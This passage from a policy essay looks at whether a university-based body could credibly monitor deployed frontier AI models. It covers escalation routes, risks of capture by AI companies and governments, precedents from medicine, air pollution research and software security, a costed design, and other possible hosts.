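In a study published on 18 November 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.

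Of those 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly said that the finding had prompted it. The researchers could trace 40 of the 211 findings into government policy, and the policy was binding in only one case.

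Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a problem quietly would count as not having responded, and so would one that announced a new safeguard without saying who had suggested it. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed account of a repaired weakness can help people attack similar systems. They may also have disagreed with some of the findings. Reports from the summer of 2026 had been public for only a few months when the study came out. The study also doesn't show how a company would treat a formal recommendation to halt a deployment, which is a much bigger request than most evaluators make.

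A monitor that relied on the public record couldn't tell a quiet repair from no repair. It would need the company to reply in writing by a fixed date, and would then have to test the repair. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who stay inside a company could check that a repair still works after the surrounding systems change. They also want companies to publish which recommendations they intend to adopt and report on their progress. Stephen Casper worked on both the GovAI paper and the Belfer study, so the two are not entirely independent support for this idea.

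OpenAI's recent pauses are better evidence that a company will stop when it is worried. Besides the September suspension, it stopped some training of its newest model for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned training run. These decisions presumably delayed its work and cost it money, but OpenAI made them itself, and they did not take a product away from any customer.

Companies would therefore probably obey a monitor on filters and single tools, and often on returning to an older model. But unlike most trial sponsors, a company told to withdraw its main product would lose revenue immediately, and the loss might be permanent if its customers moved to a rival.

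### Going to the board, a regulator or the public

If the company's managers reject the monitor's advice, the monitor needs someone else to tell. The GovAI paper recommends that each company make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.

The board matters because a company's leaders can overrule their own safety staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The internal group therefore has roughly the same power as a DMC. The leaders could also overrule a university that reported only to them, whereas the board committee can delay a release.

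Directors can also see confidential details and act within hours. But they are responsible for the company's future and usually hear about its problems from its managers. A monitor should be able to call a meeting with them and speak without managers in the room. This would work like a DMC's closed session, except that the people deciding would be present.

The choice of regulator depends on where the company operates. In the United States, the federal government's voluntary process covers models only before release, so it would not cover a university's evidence about a model already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* explains that the process measures cyberattack abilities in a classified assessment. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

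A proposed federal law might help. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Six months is far too long to wait when a deployment needs to be halted, but the department would have a reason to listen between assessments. In September, California passed a law under which the state will approve evaluators, but companies don't have to use them.

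The European Commission has more power because the EU's AI Act lets it ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine the company for refusing. It may still lack good information. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of such incidents. A university monitor could do such an investigation, if its contract allowed it to share what it knew.

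Going public is a university's easiest option. All the findings in the Belfer study were public, yet most drew no visible response, which suggests that publicity is weak when used alone. It may work better by alerting people with more power, as when the Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. But describing a weakness before the company has fixed it could help criminals, and a premature warning could frighten people away from a useful service, which was the fear when AstraZeneca's monitors challenged its vaccine figures.

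A contract could combine these options with deadlines. The monitor would go to the board as soon as managers refused its advice, or after a day without an answer. If people outside the company were in immediate danger, it would tell a regulator at the same time. If after 30 days the company had neither acted nor given a convincing reason not to, the monitor could publish. The contract would have to say that none of this breaches confidentiality, or the monitor's staff would face the same threat of a lawsuit that keeps DMC members quiet.

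The monitor could keep its first public statement very short, naming the model, giving the date it recommended a restriction, and saying that the company had not followed the advice. That would reveal no trade secrets and give attackers little help, but customers, journalists and legislators would know what to ask.

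## How could AI companies capture a university-based monitor?

A contract can let a monitor take its advice to the board, a regulator or the public, but somebody at the monitor still has to decide to do so. A monitor is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the companies it monitors, which can happen without bribery or planning. For example, a director may soften a report because the university hopes the company will fund a new laboratory, yet sincerely believe that the softer wording is fairer.

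### Research grants

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings, because researchers have run thousands of trials by similar methods and usually declare who paid. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, 63 or 64 in every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

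The company-funded studies did at least as well on the usual checks of method. They randomised patients as well as the others did and were better at blinding, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies can drop unpromising drugs before paying for a large trial. But companies can also test a new drug against a weak rival, and checking the calculations would not reveal this. An AI monitor could likewise do every calculation correctly and still mislead people if the company had chosen the question.

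Bringing in other funders may help protect a monitor from capture. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 prominent trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. Public funders may pick harder questions, so the mixed funding may not explain the difference.

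American cigarette makers used grants to influence a whole field of research. In 1954, the heads of the largest companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it, because they could use it to raise doubts about the dangers of smoking. A board of respected scientists chose most of the council's grants to university researchers. Much of the work was sound but had little to do with whether cigarettes caused disease. Company lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects."

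The council therefore wasn't independent, even with an independent board, because the companies set its purpose and could bypass the board. A legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* adds that in 2006 a court barred the companies from rebuilding it in another form.

A company can bias research without influencing the scientists it pays. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how it can fund scientists whose methods already tend to favour its product. The funding helps their careers, and their methods become standard. The paper gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Companies backed scientists whose methods tended to make these drugs look safe and effective, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later found that two of the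 drugs were killing patients.

Estimates of company funding in AI research depend on what is counted. A 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. As *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts, the large majority had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for one. This broad measure would include someone who held a student fellowship many years ago. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used a narrower measure and found that such companies funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies were the main funders. A university could probably staff a monitor with academics who take no company money now, but it would struggle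 to find many who never had.

### A gift to another part of the university

Companies and their founders also give money to universities as a whole, and these gifts may affect a monitor that receives none of the money. In December 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million over 15 years for a Harvard institute that studies natural and artificial intelligence. Joan Donovan, a well-known critic of Facebook, was then leading a research project on online misinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School. The school later told her that the project would have to end, and she left in 2023.

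That December, Donovan complained to Harvard, the US Department of Education and the Massachusetts attorney general. She said the school had restricted and then ended her work to protect its relationship with Meta and wealthy donors. She said the dean began to question her work after October 2021, when she spoke to a group of the school's donors about leaked Facebook documents and a former Facebook executive objected.

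Harvard said Donovan's claims of unfair treatment and donor interference were false. Its rules require a faculty member to lead each research project. Donovan was on the staff, and the school said it had tried and failed to find a professor to take over. It also said it had not fired her and had offered her part-time teaching. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it had no involvement in her departure.

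The timing fits both accounts, and no public evidence shows that the donors asked for anything. Another Harvard group published an archive of the leaked documents in 2023, which suggests Harvard had no general policy of shielding Meta. But Donovan's position was weak whatever the school's motives. A university could remove a monitor's director under an ordinary staffing rule without ever mentioning her findings. A fixed term would protect a director better, particularly if only a body outside the dean's control could end it early. The university could also publish every gift from AI companies and their founders, and keep its fundraisers away from the monitor.

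### Computing credits and model access

A monitor that analyses millions of sessions needs a lot of computing power, which AI companies can provide cheaply. The outside team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face relied on free OpenAI credits, but it was on a short visit and had no long-term budget to protect. A permanent monitor would plan its staff and methods around next year's credits, and the company could decline to renew them without giving a reason.

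Losing access to a model or its data could be just as damaging. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, social media researchers who rely on a company's official data feed may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected in other ways, because the company could cut off the feed. An AI monitor might similarly hesitate to use conversations that users donated.

Publicly funded computing would reduce a monitor's dependence on AI companies, though perhaps not end it. The US government's pilot programme for academics, the National AI Research Resource, relies partly on credits that technology companies donate. A monitor could instead ask each company to commit credits and access for several years, on terms that don't let the company withdraw them after an unfavourable report.

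### Joint appointments and later jobs

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of language-processing research, defines a conflict of interest as any interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person acts on it. It counts any academic who also works for a company as having one. Carnegie Mellon would face this problem if it hosted a monitor, because Zico Kolter, a professor there, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. The university could keep him out of the monitor's work, but his colleagues might still be reluctant to criticise a company he helps to govern.

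Hopes of a later job at an AI company are harder to regulate because nobody has to declare them. About 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry, according to research cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). A junior researcher on the monitor's staff may be writing about a company she expects to apply to next year, and she has little to gain from a reputation for being difficult. But companies also value people who find faults, so her criticism could also help her get hired.

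*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit roles. The waiting period for people joining the monitor is easier to enforce, since the monitor can refuse to let a former employee assess her old company.

### Letting in only friendly groups

A company that controls access can choose evaluators who are honest and able but share its outlook. For the studies of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to it. They could pick their own colleagues, but only from people who had taken part in Meta's earlier data-sharing project, and they needed Meta's approval for every experimental design.

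Such relationships can give a small group a lot of influence over a field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, using public records to find funding, joint work or employment that linked the 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 21% of authors had any such tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had ties, and 34% of the academic editors who decided which papers to publish had them too.

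The study can't establish whether companies seek out successful scientists or help make them successful. The researchers disclose some industry links of their own. Two of them belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

AI companies are now choosing their evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and is talking to other organisations. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. In Just Security's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Evelyn Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

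In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the non-profits are independent enough. He maps the links around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to an oil company paying for its own environmental inspectors through a charity.

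Bak-Coleman's map documents relationships but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. METR has published unflattering reports on OpenAI's monitoring, which counts somewhat against his argument. But under METR's own conflict policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, and some would. Moving to a university wouldn't resolve this concern, since Bak-Coleman includes a Georgetown University centre in the same network.

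*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. But a company could still choose among the evaluators who accept those terms. The problem is fully solved only if someone else chooses the evaluator, or if the company admits any group that meets published conditions.

### Review of drafts

A company that checks a report for errors and confidential information before publication can also ask for small changes to tone and emphasis. A monitor that needs the company's continued cooperation may accept most of them, and readers would see only the final version.

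The AI Evaluator Forum wants to let companies remove material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy, security or intellectual property. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses one of Anthropic's own risk reports. It includes a section on redactions, and METR tries to mark conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report, so it could judge whether the cuts mattered.

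Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR evaluators now at Anthropic can publish their safety findings without a company veto. Evaluators could still censor themselves, however. A university monitor could keep a dated copy of each draft it sent to a company and let a later reviewer compare it with the published version. Staff who knew this might happen would find it easier to refuse a request to soften a warning.

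### Legal threats

A lawsuit can punish a critic even if the company loses. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used data collected from the site to report a rise in hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but by then the group had spent months defending itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X also told some academics to delete all the data they had obtained from it or pay $42,000 a month.

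Companies get much of this power from the terms researchers accept in exchange for data. A typical agreement requires researchers to delete any post the company deletes, which protects users' privacy but also removes the worst material from the study. A university monitoring AI could have the same problem if a company deleted dangerous conversations after 30 days and required the university to do the same.

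The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lawmakers and companies create a safe harbour, a promise that auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice won't face legal penalties. Until such a law exists, the monitor would need that promise written into its contract and enough money to enforce it. Because the university's lawyers represent the whole university, they may prefer a quiet settlement to a long defence of one report.

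### Choosing what to measure

A company that controls what a monitor looks for can capture it even if the monitor is completely free to report its findings. Meta's current project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, gives four academic laboratories data about teenage users. The laboratories may not request the particular posts that those teenagers saw or shared, so they cannot check the finding that most needs checking. Meta's own researchers had found that teenagers who worried about their bodies saw more than three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers (10.5% of their feeds against 3.3%).

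The choice of statistical standards can also shape a study's conclusions. In one of the 2020 election studies, people who stopped using Facebook were less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Because the researchers had tested several outcomes, they applied a correction, which was good practice. It raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so they did not count the result as significant. But Meta's earlier research on Facebook's benefits to well-being had used a limit of 0.1, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, and the election result would have met it. Applying a more lenient standard to benefits than to harms will make almost any product look better. A drug trial's monitoring committee does roughly the reverse when it requires less evidence of harm than of benefit.

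Company ties are also associated with what academics choose to study. In the 295 social media papers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found these ties unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies may have steered scientists towards studying user behaviour or supported those already interested in it, but the effect on the public record would be much the same. An AI company might prefer a monitor to study how criminals trick its chatbot rather than whether the chatbot's design encourages lonely people to depend on it.

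The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers.

Experts can adopt a company's view of a question even when the company doesn't pay them. When the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, formed a committee on supposedly safer tobacco products, Philip Morris argued that the committee should hear from everyone with a stake in the subject. The committee invited the tobacco companies to share information. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of the companies' internal documents, says that lawyers and consultants helped the companies prepare their messages, and that the companies were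 satisfied with the committee's report. An AI monitor has to talk to the company it monitors, because only the company's engineers understand some of its systems. But it can keep a public record of those meetings and also hear from victims and outside critics.

### Pressure from governments

Politicians can also put pressure on a university that hosts a monitor. The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied the abuse of social media. During the 2020 election, it worked with the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting, and the partners reported some posts to the platforms. Republicans in Congress accused the partners of helping the government censor conservatives. A House committee chaired by Jim Jordan subpoenaed Stanford's records in 2023, and conservative activists sued.

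The legal costs reportedly ran into millions of dollars. By June 2024 the observatory's founding director had stepped down, Stanford had let its research manager's contract lapse, and most of the election work had ended. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, and said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue. Both explanations could be true, since a research group under investigation is harder to fund. The University of Washington's centre faced similar demands and is still operating.

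Since 2025 the federal government has used research money more directly to pressure universities. In March it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. In July Columbia agreed to pay more than $200 million in a settlement that restored most of the funding. When Harvard rejected the government's demands, the government froze more than $2 billion in grants to the university. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful in September, and the government appealed. The National Science Foundation, a major public funder of research, also cancelled grants for the study of misinformation.

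None of these disputes was about AI monitoring, but they show how much a university's leaders could have at stake. If a monitor recommended halting a model that the White House favoured, officials could threaten the university's unrelated research, such as its work on cancer. They could also press the monitor to find fault with a company they disliked.

AI evaluators already have political opponents. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares them to what it calls the "censorship industry" and attacks METR in particular. The foundation is a partisan campaign group with no official power, but it had published attacks on the Stanford observatory's election work before Congress took up similar accusations. A monitor could prepare by keeping clear records of what it tells the government and setting aside money to defend itself against lawsuits.

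### Do academics have enough protection already?

Tenure gives a professor a permanent post that the university can't easily end because of an unpopular finding. That protection would be valuable for a monitor's director, and a consulting firm can't offer it. But Donovan did not have tenure, and most of a monitor's analysts and engineers wouldn't either. Tenure also protects only a professor's job and salary. If a company withdrew its data or a funder stopped paying for staff, a tenured director could still speak freely but would soon have little new to report.

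Having many funders makes a monitor harder to capture if they don't all want the same thing. But the few frontier AI companies share an interest in avoiding strict rules, so money from all of them would protect a monitor that angers one company better than one that angers the whole industry. Charities and government grants would diversify the funding, although some charities have donors who invest in AI, and the US government has withdrawn grants before.

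Disclosure lets readers judge company ties for themselves, but researchers often don't disclose them. Of the 295 social media papers, 49% had at least one author with a recent company tie that journal rules would cover, while only 20% mentioned any link to a company. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such a tie. Many of the authors may have thought an old grant was irrelevant. The true figures are probably higher, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* points to the same problem in an article on how to regulate AI, where five of the 17 authors did not disclose their roles at AI and technology companies.

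Fully disclosing company funding would not be enough. Drug trials usually name their sponsors, yet Cochrane found that company-funded studies still reported more favourable results. A reader who knows that a company paid for a report can't tell how much to discount it, and may dismiss an honest one.

Paid auditors have the same incentives as a university monitor. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic while selling services based on Anthropic's models, and non-profit evaluators also need companies to give them access. A university is exposed in ways that these organisations are not, because donors and governments can put pressure on parts of it unrelated to AI. But it also has income from students, patients and endowments, which no AI company controls. A consulting firm that lost its largest AI client might have to break up its evaluation team. A university could keep the monitor running for a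 year or two while it looked for new funding, provided its leaders had promised to do so before the first unwelcome report.

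## What form could a credible university monitor take, and would another host do better?

How easily companies could capture a monitor depends largely on who pays it, who appoints its board and who can dismiss its director. People in air pollution research, medicine and computer security have already had to settle these questions with industry, and a university could borrow from all three fields.

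### Precedents from cars, drugs and software

In 1977 US law began to require carmakers to test how vehicle emissions affect health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms and produced rival, defensive research. In 1980 they jointly launched the Health Effects Institute, an independent non-profit in Boston. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, explains how it works in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*.

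The EPA's administrator and the main company sponsors agree on who sits on the institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. One chooses studies by competition, and the other reviews the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for each five-year plan, but they have no part in selecting, supervising or reviewing studies. The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, with the reviewers' commentary.

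The Health Effects Institute faced its hardest test when lawmakers and industry groups attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths and formed the scientific basis for the 1997 air standards. The institute's researchers obtained the original data, protected the participants' privacy, and confirmed the findings in 2000. The institute tells this story with pride, but the episode does show a body partly funded by carmakers upholding results that industry had disputed. Nineteen makers of vehicles and engines now sponsor the institute alongside the EPA.

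The institute takes no policy positions because its board fears that people would read later results as a defence of earlier opinions. An AI monitor has to take positions, since part of its job is to recommend halts, but it can separate the people who measure from the people who recommend, as a drug trial does with its independent statistician and its data monitoring committee.

Yale University's Open Data Access (YODA) Project decides which researchers may use certain companies' clinical trial data. It began in 2011 with the device maker Medtronic, and Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. The companies pay the entire cost, but Yale has the final say on every request, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (2018) by Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, several of whom work for the two companies.

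By August 2018 YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data, approved 90 and rejected none. That record shows that a large company will let a university control access to its data if they agree on the rules first, though it can't show how Yale would fare in a serious dispute with the company. Yale also has power only over companies that join. Bayer refused to give the ROCKET AF data to Harlan Krumholz, one of the project's leaders.

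Access also produced less research than one might expect. Of the 82 projects that had received data, 11 had published and 19 had stopped because the researchers lacked time or could not manage the statistics on the secure platform. The platform doesn't let researchers download data, and the Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) warned that such a restriction could make it harder to combine data from different trials. An AI monitor that relied on professors' spare time would probably have similar trouble, and its records would be far larger and messier.

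Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has handled thousands of security flaws in other people's software. The US defence department's research agency had it set up in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet, and the government is still its main funder. CERT tells the software's maker about a flaw and normally publishes it 45 days later, whether or not the maker has fixed it. CERT can't order a company to do anything, but the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

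Government money also had a drawback. In 2014 researchers at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT found a way to identify users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and the FBI obtained the results by subpoena. A monitor holding people's chatbot conversations could also be subpoenaed, which is a good reason to hold as few as possible.

### One possible design

Four universities could jointly own a non-profit corporation that does the monitoring. One would house the staff, and the other three could vote to move the monitor if the host came under pressure. At least one should be outside the United States, because the federal government could threaten research funding for all the American ones. Joint ownership would also make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient university. Getting four universities' lawyers to agree would be slow, so the universities should settle the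 rules at the start and leave daily decisions to a director. The director would serve a fixed five-year term, and only the monitor's board could end it early.

The board would have nine part-time members, including statisticians, security specialists, doctors and lawyers. The universities would choose five members, and scientific societies and consumer groups would choose the other four. The Health Effects Institute can let companies help approve its board because the EPA can block anyone too friendly to them. American AI companies face no equivalent regulator, so they should not have a veto. A company could object to a candidate only by naming a conflict of interest, and the monitor would publish the objection. Members would serve a single six-year term, so they would have no reason to try to win reappointment.

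A part-time board can't follow systems that change every week, so the monitor would employ 36 technical staff, ten for each of three companies and six shared, with 12 more people for law, security and administration. The technical staff would publish measurements under their own names, and the board would decide what to recommend. If the board rejected a warning from the staff, readers could still see the evidence behind it.

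Each company would pay a levy fixed for five years. Without a law requiring it, the levy would be a contractual subscription, so companies should put the whole sum into a trust at the start. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a proposal to pair multiyear funding with access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Renewal would still give companies some influence in the fifth year, so they should have to decide on it in the third, with two years of money left.

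The contract would give the monitor's staff employee-like access at the company's offices, samples of customers' conversations in a secure room, and a dated log of changes to models and filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds a useful rule that findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A clean report on one model would then expire when the company replaced that model, and the company could no longer quote the report.

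The company would have 30 days to ask for redactions, on narrow grounds such as privacy and security, and its silence would count as consent. The monitor would decide disputes about tone and emphasis itself, and an outside arbitrator would decide disputes about secrets. Urgent warnings would go by the faster route to the company's board and to regulators.

To protect the monitor legally, the company would promise not to sue it over work done in good faith, and would cover its costs if someone else sued. The only exceptions to that cover would be the narrow ones, such as fraud, that Fleming and colleagues proposed for DMC members. The contract would also name the regulators the monitor may contact without permission. If Congress ever licenses AI evaluators, the monitor should apply, because a licence could turn a contractual right into a statutory one.

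### What would it cost?

The estimate below is for three companies. The pay and lump sums are rough assumptions. The price of an investigation is the value of the computing credits that outside investigators used to study the Hugging Face attack.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 36 people at $400,000 each, including benefits | $14.4 million |
| Other staff | 12 people at $200,000 each | $2.4 million |
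| Board | 9 members, 40 days each, $2,000 a day | $0.7 million |
| Computing for investigations | 12 at $400,000 each | $4.8 million |
| Computing for routine samples | 100,000 sessions a day per company, two cents each | $2.2 million |
| Offices, secure rooms, travel | Lump sum | $3.0 million |
| Insurance and legal reserve | Lump sum | $2.0 million |
| Pay during waiting periods | Six leavers, half a year's pay each | $1.2 million |
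| University overheads | 15% of the items above | $4.6 million |
| Total | | $35.3 million |

The assumption about pay is the least certain. If the monitor had to spend $1 million on each technical employee to compete with AI companies, the total would rise to about $62 million.

For comparison, EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports an agency grant to the institute of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. If industry contributed about as much, the institute's core budget was about $10 million a year. The AI monitor would cost over three times that, but less than a fifth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to put into its work with Accenture.

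Five years of the levy would come to about $177 million, or $59 million per company if split evenly. An endowment would be safer, since nobody would have to renew it. But at a spending rate of 4%, it would need nearly $900 million to produce $35.3 million a year. Few donors could give that much, and several of them made their money in technology. A levy with a year's costs in reserve is more realistic.

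### The evaluators' five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 offers a test for this design, set by evaluators themselves. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, says in its *Governance* that more than 200 people have signed. Many signatories run organisations that would gain work if companies accepted the letter's terms. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but a company might fairly ask for a second opinion.

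| Condition in the letter | What the design offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the company | No company seats on the board; a levy that doesn't depend on findings | Partly met |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Other evaluators may work alongside it, and staff may publish disagreements | Met if companies admit others |
| Transparency | Published terms and findings; direct access to the company's board | Met |
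| Protection from retaliation | Money paid in advance; a promise not to sue | Met for five years |
| Access like that of senior staff | Employee-like access, with a secure room for customer data | Met on paper |

The first condition is the hardest for a university to meet, because it rules out other significant business with the company. Leading universities buy AI services, accept research grants from AI companies and license inventions to them. A separate corporation owned by universities could formally meet the condition even if its owners did not. Extending the ban to the owners would exclude nearly every university with the necessary skills. The owners could at least publish every contract and gift, and bar anyone who negotiates them from dealing with the monitor.

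The fifth condition allows exceptions to protect sensitive customer data. That is sensible for an evaluator studying how a company trains its models or controls its internal agents. But a deployment monitor needs a separate right to samples of real conversations, because a company could meet the condition in full without providing any, and the monitor then couldn't measure fraud or self-harm among the public.

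None of the five conditions requires the company to act on what evaluators find. They describe a credible monitor, but its influence has to come from deadlines, the company's directors and the law.

### Would another host do better?

The table compares the likely hosts. Its entries are judgements, and a good contract or a bad one could change several of them.

| Host | Independence | Skill | Speed | Security | Staying power | Authority |
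|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Fair; donors and governments can press it | Strong in statistics, weaker in running large AI systems | Slow | Good in separate premises | High | Contract only |
| Non-profit evaluator | Good if it refuses company money | Very strong, but small teams | Fast | Good at the company's offices | Low; relies on a few donors | Contract only |
| Audit or consulting firm | Weak if it sells the client other services | Broad, with many staff | Fast | Good | High while clients pay | Contract only |
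| Government institute | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Strong in Britain | Varies | Very good | Depends on the next government | High if a law backs it |
| Company-funded board | Fair with a trust; the company sets its remit | Strong on judgement, few engineers | Slow | Good for small caseloads | Depends on the company | Whatever the company grants |

The case for private auditors rests mainly on capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* questions whether governments alone have enough expertise and agility, and calls for rapid growth in the number of for-profit and non-profit auditors. It notes that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. An auditor that lacks a skill can subcontract or join a consortium.

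Private auditors can avoid Accenture's conflict of interest. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a non-profit auditor called AVERI. It took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses money from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But such an auditor needs other funding, and one that depends on donations may not last as long as a university.

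*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Universities might be better suited to this job than to monitoring itself, because rechecking a sample of audits takes care and statistical skill but doesn't require staff on call around the clock.

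Outside monitors can find some problems without being able to build the system they are checking. One METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks without being able to build Claude alone, and DMC members who spot an excess of deaths could rarely have invented the drug. *The Inspector*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that auditing a frontier model takes the same skill as building one, which would make independent oversight impossible under any outside host. The objection is stronger for hidden faults inside a model, where the company's own researchers are also often unsure what they are looking at.

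### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government authorise several competing private organisations to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified companies would gain protection from certain lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball prefers to regulate companies as a whole because models change so often that rules tied to a particular model soon go out of date.

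The proposal would give companies a reason to join, which the university design does not. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for outside verification by citing the hacking incidents of July 2026, which the public learned about only because the companies disclosed them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification and where Ball is a fellow. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the related idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

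Competition could improve the regulators' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient regulators. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the danger loses its own money. Insurers therefore have a better incentive than auditors to judge risk accurately, at least for harms they can price. They may care less about a catastrophe too large for them to cover, since they would go bankrupt before paying the full loss.

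Ball's legal shield would also make a monitor's mistakes more harmful. If a licensed monitor wrongly approved a company's safeguards, fraud victims might lose both their savings and the right to sue. A university consortium could compete for a licence under such a law, but the government should assign monitors to companies, or at least stop a company from dismissing one after a bad report.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can teach

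Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that began hearing cases in 2020, is the closest thing in technology to a company-funded monitor. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

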